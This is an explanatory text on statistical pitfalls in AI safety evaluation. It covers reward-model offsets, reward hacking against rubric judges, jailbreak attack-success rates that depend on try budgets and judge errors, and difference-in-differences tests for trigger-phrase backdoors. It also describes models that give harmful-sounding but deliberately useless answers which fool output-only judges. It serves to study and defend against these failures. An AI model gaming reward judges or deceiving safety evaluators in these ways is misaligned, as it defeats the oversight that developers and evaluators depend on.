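Reward models are judges too, and one bias in their scores cancels exactly because of how developers train them. The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label showing which answer a person preferred. Training fits the logistic model of side-by-side verdicts to these labels, with the gap in reward as the quality gap. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, then:

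chance that a person prefers y1 to y2 = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Now add an amount c(x) to every reward, where c can be any function of the prompt:

[r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

The predicted preferences stay the same, so the altered reward model fits the labels exactly as well as the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves this as a proposition. The two reward models below would fit the same labels equally well, although B adds 5 to every reward on the malware request:

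| Request and answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lock picking, refusal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lock picking, instructions | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Malware, refusal | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Malware, instructions | −2.0 | 3.0 |

Reward models A and B both score a refusal 3 points above compliance on the malware request and on the lock-picking request. But B scores malware instructions higher than a refusal to explain lock picking, while A scores them lower. The labels don't support either ordering, so raw rewards can't be compared across prompts.

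An evaluator who gives both arms the same prompts doesn't need to know the offset c(x), because it drops out of every within-pair difference. If the arms get different prompts, the difference in their average offsets becomes part of the result. The offset also affects a fixed cutoff, such as blocking every answer with a reward below zero, since zero can mean something different on each prompt. A neural network will probably give similar prompts similar offsets, but the labels don't ensure that those offsets are correct. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that rewards are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

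*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. The "true" reward is whatever explains the labels, so if people chose longer answers because they looked thorough, it includes a bonus for length. That bonus does not cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, because they can differ in length.

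### Measuring what a reward model rewards

An evaluator could measure a bonus for length by comparing the average reward of long answers with that of short ones. But long answers may also be better informed or better formatted, and this estimate attributes the effects of those differences to length. The evaluator could instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only its length, but the language model makes other changes too.

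Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with those incidental edits by rewriting twice:

1. Label each answer according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have it reverse the attribute again in the rewritten answer.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the reward of the one without the attribute from the reward of the one with it.
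5. Average these differences over all the answers.

The original answer's reward is never used. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its reward. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel, and GPT-4o, the rewriter, corrected them without being asked:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
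| Original ("It wsa great to see smoe...") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see some...") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite ("It was great to see some...") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Both rewrites correct the original's typos, so the effect of the correction cancels.

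### What RATE has to assume

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The incidental edits must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. Let e1 be the average reward from incidental edits in the rewrites with the attribute, and e0 the same average in the rewrites without it. If the edits add to the reward, then:

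RATE estimate = true effect + (e1 − e0)

This is the same identity as for a judge's errors in two arms. The last term is zero only if the edits are worth the same in both directions, which may not be true for length. Suppose a rewriter told to lengthen an answer also adds headings worth 0.4 points, while one told to shorten it also corrects the spelling, which is worth 0.1. RATE then overstates the effect of length by 0.3 points.

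Some indirect evidence suggests that the direction of a rewrite matters. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality of direct rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one, and a second judge also found a gap. These ratings don't show whether the extra flaws changed the reward, so they are a reason to check RATE's assumption but don't refute it.

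Repeated rewriting can cause a different error if each pass polishes the text a little more. Suppose this extra polish raises the second rewrite's score by g points relative to the first. For answers that originally had the attribute, the second rewrite has it too, so the estimate of the attribute's effect is g too high. For the other answers, the estimate is g too low. These errors cancel in the average if half of the originals have the attribute, but if 80% do, the average estimate is 0.6g too high.

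Interactions between length and the rewriter's other edits leave an error even when those edits are identical in both directions. Suppose that lengthening an answer without headings adds 1.0 to its reward, and that headings add 0.5 to a long answer but only 0.1 to a short one. If none of the originals has headings and the rewriter always adds them, RATE compares a long answer with headings to a short answer with headings and estimates the effect of length as 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. This is correct for answers in the rewriter's style but 0.4 too high for the original answers.

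The effect of length alone is also hard to define, because lengthening an answer changes something else too. A rewriter can add facts, examples or padding, and a reward model may score each differently. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the rewriting instructions changes the attribute being measured.

### Tests of RATE

In the full typo experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimates stayed close to zero. The test suits RATE well because GPT-4o almost always corrects typos, whichever direction it is rewriting in.

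A second experiment used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and length as the attribute. The researchers varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and made the opposite change among negative reviews. The naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply as length became more correlated with positive sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate remained stable. In a third experiment, on helpfulness, the researchers made helpful answers more or less complex. The true effect was unknown but should have stayed constant. RATE's estimate was nearly constant, while the naive one increased.

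For leading reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects than RATE did for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One model designed to reduce several biases, including length bias, also improved less than the naive estimates indicated.

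In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used ten reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average reward and the concise ones the lowest. The paper presents this as length bias, but the detailed answers also contained more information, so a reward model that rewarded only information could have produced the same ranking. RATE's smaller estimates make that explanation more plausible but don't prove it, because the extra length in RATE's rewrites may differ from the extra length in real answers.

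RATE measures how much an attribute changes a reward model's score. An evaluator can roughly estimate the resulting bias in a comparison by multiplying that effect by the difference in how common the attribute is in the two sets of answers. If being long adds 0.5 points, and 80% of the trained model's answers are long compared with 40% of the earlier model's, length contributes about 0.2 points to the observed difference.

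### When one arm has been trained on the scorer

A developer may also train a model against a reward model and then use the same reward model to measure the improvement. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise, and describes reward hacking as training that increases the average bias. Any such increase is counted in the measured gain. The average bias tends to rise because training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates. It then differs between the trained model and the original, so using identical prompts and the same judge for both doesn't remove it.

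Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. The same is true of any bias c(x) that depends only on the prompt x, as long as the choice is between answers to the same prompt.

Selection can produce a false gain even without training. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and that true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the answer with the highest reward will score about 2.5 points above a typical answer, but only about 1.25 points of that gain will be better quality, and the rest will be scoring error.

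Rewriting a prompt can have the same effect. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt led the model to use vocabulary the judge favored, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the classic demonstration of this problem by Gao and colleagues (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained other reward models to imitate it. As training against an imitation moved a model further from its starting point, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of that distance, then fell.

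Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is how far the model may move, measured as KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further brings no more true reward. More data raises the maximum gain very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million would raise it by about 9%.

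### Recent cases with numbers

Many developers now train with a language-model judge that checks answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, grade the model's answers on a separate test. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points, so 15 points of the apparent improvement showed up only in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

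The researchers correctly argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve but couldn't make the two curves diverge. But they acknowledge that Sonnet's errors could have changed as the answers changed. They found other signs of reward hacking, such as late answers made up largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal reasoning model against an imperfect reward cut its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test examples. After training, the model failed on 141 examples it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

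Checking a judge before training may not reveal the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria for medical answers from the untrained model. They then trained the model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met at each checkpoint, all three panel members rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

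Training the medical model with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The rubrics probably explain much of the reversal, since about 90% of the weight in a sample of them went to things an answer should contain and little to errors it should avoid. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

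The panel without the rubric could also be wrong, for instance by penalising long answers too heavily. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain by a penalty on length, although language models also judged correctness.

### When should an evaluator control for length?

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that simply asking a model for shorter or longer answers could change its win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

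They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the two win rates became 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

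The correction treats length as a nuisance, which is right if the judge rewards extra words that users don't value. But training can also make answers longer by adding information that users need, and then part of its benefit comes through length. The regression can't tell these cases apart, since in both of them longer answers win more often. Human votes collected by Hu and colleagues suggest that the correction can remove too much:

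| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate | Judge's raw win rate | Judge's length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Prompted to be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates are closer to the human win rates in every row. However, people may share the judge's bias towards long answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the extra length was useful.

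Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths before judging, by comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. They tested models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 with matched lengths. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching, but the gains with and without matching aren't strictly comparable, because matching also changes the baseline answers that the model has to beat.

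A second measure that doesn't reward length can help show how much of an effect depends on length. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers removed internal directions linked to empathy from a Gemma model. GPT-4o's rating of the model's cognitive empathy fell by 0.40 points, but by only 0.13 when the researchers held length and prompt fixed, with an interval that included zero. Scores from a classifier that did not reward length still fell. Removing the directions therefore seems to have reduced empathy, but much of the fall in GPT-4o's rating came from shorter answers.

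The estimated size of a bias also depends on what else the analysis controls for. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from a French chatbot arena and found that bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11.0% when the model also included length and language. Controlling for formatting changed which outside rankings the arena's ranking resembled, but the evidence didn't show whether the adjusted or unadjusted ranking was better.

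Evaluators should also expect developers to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. An early version of the regression attributed the cut answers' poor results to their length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

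Length control is especially unsuitable for measuring a change from harmful answers to refusals. If safety training replaces long harmful instructions with two-sentence refusals, the new answers are short because the model refuses, and hardly any of the harmful answers are that short. The regression therefore has to extrapolate how the judge would compare answers that neither model gives. The developer should compare the actual answers and check separately whether the judge rates short harmful answers as safe.

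An evaluator who isn't sure whether to correct for length can report the comparison with and without the correction, along with the average length in each arm. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B on both raw and length-controlled win rates with all three judges, so the ranking of these two models doesn't depend on the length correction.

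## Why can attack success rates mislead even with one judge for all?

Red teams, the people or programs that attack a model to find its weaknesses, usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that the judge marks as harmful. Researchers compare these rates to decide which of two models is safer or which of two attacks is stronger, and they normally use the same judge throughout.

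According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate validly measures its own quantity. A shared judge doesn't guarantee either condition. If one attack gets hundreds of tries and the other gets one, the rates estimate different things even with a perfect judge. If the judge makes different mistakes on answers from different attacks or models, at least one rate is inaccurate.

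### How many tries does each attack get?

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, not the share of attempts that worked. An attack can therefore score higher just by making more attempts at each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B. For the new attack, the study generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one, which the judge then marked. The established attack got one response per request. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Two attacks that are equally effective per response could therefore score 1% and 98%. The new attack may still be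 better, but we can't tell from the reported rates. A fair test would have given the established attack 392 tries per request too.

Repeating a plain request many times can produce a high success rate without any attack. The researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and the judge marked at least one response as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the study that had compiled those requests, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is little evidence that the best attack beat repetition. A new attack that gets 50 tries needs to beat 50 repetitions of the plain request, because comparing it with a single plain request makes it look better than it is.

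Some of the 83% weren't safety failures. The set of "harmful" requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers judged that, of its ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If both arms answer such questions, the extra successes cancel in the difference. But if safety training makes the model in one arm refuse harmless questions about politics, its attack success rate falls and it looks safer.

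Giving both arms the same number of tries makes their rates comparable, but the winner can still depend on the number. Suppose one attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 5% chance on every request. With a perfect judge and independent tries, the success rates would be:

| | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works on 30% of requests | 30% | 30% | 30% |
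| 5% chance on every request | 5% | 40% | 92% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they compared different settings of the same model. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate over 49 tries varied a good deal. Under some settings, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and many of those requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

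Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the ranking of two jailbreaks reversed when both were allowed the same number of tries. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They tested eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests. On one model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 tries per request, and an attack that uses fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% with one try. When both attacks were allowed five tries, the rates became 16% and 66%, so the rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. They ran the experiment only once, but a swing of 82 points is too large to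 blame on the choice of 50 requests.

An evaluator can avoid choosing one number by reporting the success rate at several budgets, though equal numbers of tries still don't equalise effort.

### More tries, more false alarms

Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and neither of two attacks ever obtains anything harmful. An attack with one try per request scores 2%. An attack with 50 tries per request scores 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, if the judge's mistakes are independent. The second attack appears 62 points stronger even though both are useless and the judge treats every response in the same way.

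The false alarms don't cancel because the judge's error rate is the same per response, but the attacks are compared per request. With 50 tries, the judge clears a request only if it clears all 50 responses. Its specificity per request is therefore 98% for the attack with one try and 36% for the attack with 50. Giving the attacks unequal budgets makes the judge's bias differ between them.

If both attacks get 50 tries, their false alarm rates are equal again, but a judge this error-prone would hide most of any real difference. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which can't exceed 0.36 per request here, even if the judge never misses a harmful response. A true gap of 20 points would appear as about 7 points at most.

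Nguyen and colleagues give a milder example, in which a judge with a 1% false alarm rate per response has a 39.5% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 50 responses. Over 392 responses, the chance is 98%. An attack that really works 1% of the time would also have a 98% success rate over 392 tries with a perfect judge, so that rate could reflect either false alarms or real successes.

These figures are for independent mistakes, and real mistakes probably repeat. If the judge always misreads answers to the same 2% of requests and never misreads any others, the false alarm rate stays at 2% however many tries there are. But many attacks submit whichever response a scoring model rates as most harmful, which favours responses whose harm is overrated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that selecting with a separate scoring model gave only a modestly lower success rate than letting the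 judge pick from all the responses. In the 2023 study, the scoring model was trained in the same way as the judge and on similar data, so the two probably share many mistakes.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Even when every attack gets only one try, a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can make one look more dangerous than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. On average, the judge's labels give an attack success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second.

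The judge's error rates follow from these numbers. Let s be its sensitivity and f its false positive rate. For the first system:

accuracy: (s + 1 − f)/2 = 0.80, so s − f = 0.60

observed rate: (s + f)/2 = 0.46, so s + f = 0.92

The sensitivity is therefore 0.76 and the false positive rate 0.16. For the second system, s + f is 1.20, which gives 0.90 and 0.30. With 1,000 answers from each system, the counts are:

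| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 80 | 150 |
| Total flagged | 460 | 600 |
| Judge's mistakes | 200 | 200 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but most of those on the first are misses and most of those on the second are false alarms. Youden's J is also 0.60 for both systems, so comparing error totals or J wouldn't reveal the problem. The evaluator has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately across the two systems.

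More extreme cases than this example are possible. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is 80% accurate, the observed rate can be anything from 30%, if all the mistakes are misses, to 70%, if all are false alarms. So two equally harmful systems could appear 40 points apart even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

Chouldechova and colleagues also collect real cases from published work. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful answers, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some attacks may be especially likely to produce confused or made-up answers, which commonly used judges tend to flag as successes. One judge flagged responses containing only placeholder symbols until its developers filtered them out.

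### When style changes the verdict

Different attacks produce answers in different styles, and style alone can affect a judge's errors. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. A human annotator labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the original labels on 99% to 100% of them. So about 50% of the answers in every style were actually harmful.

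Retelling the answers as stories changed the judges' verdicts the most. The share of harmful answers that the HarmBench judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. For ShieldGemma it rose from 50% to 70%, and for WildGuard from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. These error rates imply the following numbers of flagged answers:

| Judge | Flagged out of 100, original style | Flagged out of 100, as stories |
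|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 47 |
| LLaMA Guard | 54 | 58 |

If two attacks were equally successful but one produced plain answers and the other produced stories, the HarmBench judge would rate the attack that produced stories 16 points lower, while LLaMA Guard would rate it 4 points higher. There were only 50 harmful answers, and WildGuard's increase in misses comes from five of them, so it could be partly chance. HarmBench's increase comes from twelve. Changing the style doesn't always make judges less accurate, since the bulleted lists slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

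The eight attacks in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues differ in style much more than these rewrites do. The researchers scored them with three judges. Keyword matching counts a success whenever a response contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. The third judge is a language model that follows the rubric from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), an early warning that developers of attacks often exaggerate their success. The rubric asks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table shows four of the attacks, with results combined across the three models:

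| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Each column uses one judge for every attack, yet the rankings differ widely between columns. Translation attacks, which send the request in another language, rank first of eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric-based judge, while persuasion goes from seventh to first. Fictional scenarios rank last under the classifier but second under the rubric-based judge.

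For the translation attacks, it is fairly clear that keyword matching is the judge that is wrong. The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such an answer gives the attacker nothing useful, but keyword matching counts it as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. Keyword matching accurately measures how often responses lack the listed phrases, but treating that as a measure of harm produces a much larger error for translation attacks than for attacks whose failures end in an ordinary refusal.

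The rubric-based ranking is less certain than the fall of the translation attacks. Nobody had checked this judge against human labels on these answers, and the attacks had different numbers of tries. The judge model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which may have helped that attack rank first.

Another experiment gives the rubric some support. The researchers sent Llama 2 7B the 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. All three judges had scored the model at 0% with one try per request. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. An informal manual review found a success rate of about 42%, which is closest to the rubric's result.

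### What human labels show

One remedy is to check the judge against human labels, but the result depends heavily on which answers people label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest check of this kind, compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four open models under five types of attack, including plain requests repeated many times. The paper concludes that the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

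The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On plain requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. The researchers balanced the harmful and harmless answers within each combination, which left an average of about 137 answers per combination. Each figure therefore has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, and the gap between these two is weak evidence alone because they were picked from many possible pairs. The judges' scores also often failed to rank harmful answers above harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge, another of the four judges, scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing a different cutoff for the score therefore wouldn't have helped much.

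The near-chance accuracy was measured only on answers that another judge, a classifier version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers had people label only these answers to save money, since most attacks fail and most failures are obvious refusals. As a result, that judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the sample.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. A first judge flags 200 answers, including all 100 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones. A second judge flags 80 of the harmful answers and 80 of those harmless ones, so it is right about half of the flagged sample. If the remaining 800 answers are mostly plain refusals and the second judge wrongly flags 10 of them, its accuracy on all 1,000 answers is 89%. It still reports a success rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%. The labels in the audit are useful for judging performance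 on difficult answers, which strongly affect attack success rates, but not for calculating the judge's overall error rates.

The same restriction also affects the finding that the judges often agreed on a wrong verdict, because a sample made of one judge's positives will contain an unusually large share of the mistakes that judges have in common.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested judges on sets that were not limited to flagged answers. On 400 human-labelled answers that included refusals, the best of six judges was 92.3% accurate, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. The HarmBench judge was 88.3% accurate. Eiras and colleagues had measured 83% accuracy for the same judge on their original 100 answers. Its accuracy ranges from near chance to almost 90%, depending on how researchers select the answers.

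Mu also used a second set of 330 answers that contained no refusals. People had labelled 73 of them as successful attacks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate. The best judge was 95.2% accurate. Another was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successful attacks. These figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, with 30 false alarms and 18 misses. Because these errors partly offset each other, the attack success rate based on its flags, 25.8%, is fairly close to the true rate of 22.1%.

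Even the best judge's errors matter when an attack gets many tries. That judge wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful answers in the second set as successful. At that rate, it has an 86% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 50 independent unsuccessful answers. The chance would be lower for an attack that mostly gets plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that generates up to 10,000 responses per request had the highest success rate in one comparison. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by its precision, the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. An attack like this can have low precision even if the judge makes no more mistakes per response than on other attacks. If 2 of 10,000 responses are harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless responses, there will be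 about 10 false alarms alongside the 2 real successes.

The adjustment is rough. It removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses the judge missed. It also treats each request as having only one flagged response. If half of all flagged responses are truly harmful and a request has three independent ones, the chance that at least one is harmful is 88%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

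### Answers that only sound harmful

Judges may also make more mistakes on newer models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) found that some advanced models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or otherwise useless in practice. These answers fooled every tested judge that reads only a model's output, and more capable models produced more convincing ones. How often a model gave such answers varied unpredictably, even within one model family, so an evaluator can't assume that two versions of a model give them equally often.

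Suppose the developer from the running example releases a new version of the safety-trained model. The trained model gave 100 truly harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and the judge flagged 135 answers in total. The new version also gives 100 truly harmful answers, but it replaces 200 of the plain refusals with answers that sound harmful but are useless. If the judge flags 90% of those, as it does with truly harmful answers, and still flags 5% of the remaining 700, the total rises to 90 + 180 + 35 = 305. The judge flagged the same number before any safety training, so the new version appears to have lost all the benefit of the training, although it gives no more usable help than the version it replaced.

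Whether the 180 extra flags are mistakes depends on the definition of harm. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. By that definition, the judge is right and the new version is worse. If the evaluator wants to know how much a model would help a criminal, the extra flags are false alarms. Human labels can show which flags are mistakes only if the labellers use the evaluator's definition and know enough to notice a subtle error in, say, a chemical procedure.

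Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected these answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations instead of its text. They checked the probes on tasks with verifiable answers. A developer can use this method on its own models, but an outside evaluator who sees only the text can't.

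## When does a difference-in-differences do better than a simple difference?

A judge that overrates the harmfulness of one model's style biases any comparison between that model and another, even if it scores both models. A difference-in-differences, or double difference, subtracts one model's change between two conditions from the other's. This removes the error if the judge overrates the style by the same amount in both conditions.

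Suppose a developer suspects that some training data has taught a model to give harmful answers whenever a request contains a certain trigger phrase. The developer sends the same 1,000 requests, with and without the phrase, to the trained model and to the version from before this training, which makes four cells. The training has raised the true share of harmful answers from 10% to 30% when the phrase is present and has changed nothing else. The judge overstates the trained model's rate by 6 points because of that model's new style, and overstates either model's rate by a further 10 points when the phrase is present because the wording sounds sinister.

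| | Without trigger | With trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, true | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Trained model, true | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| Untrained model, observed | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| Trained model, observed | 16% | 46% | +30 |

Comparing the two models with the trigger present gives 46 − 20 = 26 points, because the error from the wording cancels but the error from the style doesn't. Comparing the trained model with and without the trigger gives 46 − 16 = 30 points, because the style error cancels but the wording error doesn't. The double difference subtracts the other model's 10-point change from this, giving 30 − 10 = 20 points, which is the true effect.

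The double difference is right here because the judge's two errors simply add up. If k is any extra error in the cell for the trained model with the trigger, then:

observed double difference = true double difference + k

If k is 5 points, that cell reads 51% and the double difference reads 25 points.

For this kind of model, k could well be large. If the trained model writes like the untrained one until it sees the trigger, the whole 6-point style error falls in the cell for the trained model with the trigger. The double difference is then 26 points, which is no more accurate than the simple comparison between models.

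Training often changes a model's answers to ordinary requests too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that another team had fine-tuned to follow hidden decision rules. Their chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their reasoning averaged 46.7%, where 100% means that a language model can't tell their reasoning from the original's. A judge could easily score such a model differently from the original whether or not a trigger is present, and a difference-in-differences would remove the part of that error common to both conditions.

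The double difference would also remove real harm common to both conditions. If the training had raised the harmful share by 20 points both with and without the phrase, the double difference would be zero. It measures only how much more the trigger matters in the trained model, so the developer still needs the four separate rates to judge whether the model is safe.

### Parallel trends

Economists use the same design, for example, to compare wage changes in states that raise their minimum wage with wage changes in other states. They have to assume parallel trends, meaning that without the policy, average wages in both groups of states would have changed by the same amount. Likewise, the developer has to assume that, apart from the real effect of the training, adding the trigger changes both models' scores by the same amount.

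An economist can't observe what a state would have been like without its policy, but the developer can observe how the model responds to the trigger without the training. If the comparison arm is the same model before training, the assumption only has to cover the judge's errors. With another company's model as the comparison arm, the two models might respond differently to the trigger for reasons unrelated to the training.

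Comparing a trained model only with the untrained one can't isolate which part of the training caused an effect, which is a reason to add a placebo arm trained on neutral text. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training on styled text raised the rate at which a model answered ambiguous questions by 0.5 to 1.3 points, while training on neutral text lowered it by 1.4 to 1.6 points.

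### Percentage points or log-odds?

Parallel trends can hold in percentage points and fail in log-odds, or the reverse. In the trigger example, the judge's errors add to the rates, so they cancel when the double difference is measured in percentage points. In log-odds, the observed double difference is 0.69, about half the true value of 1.35.

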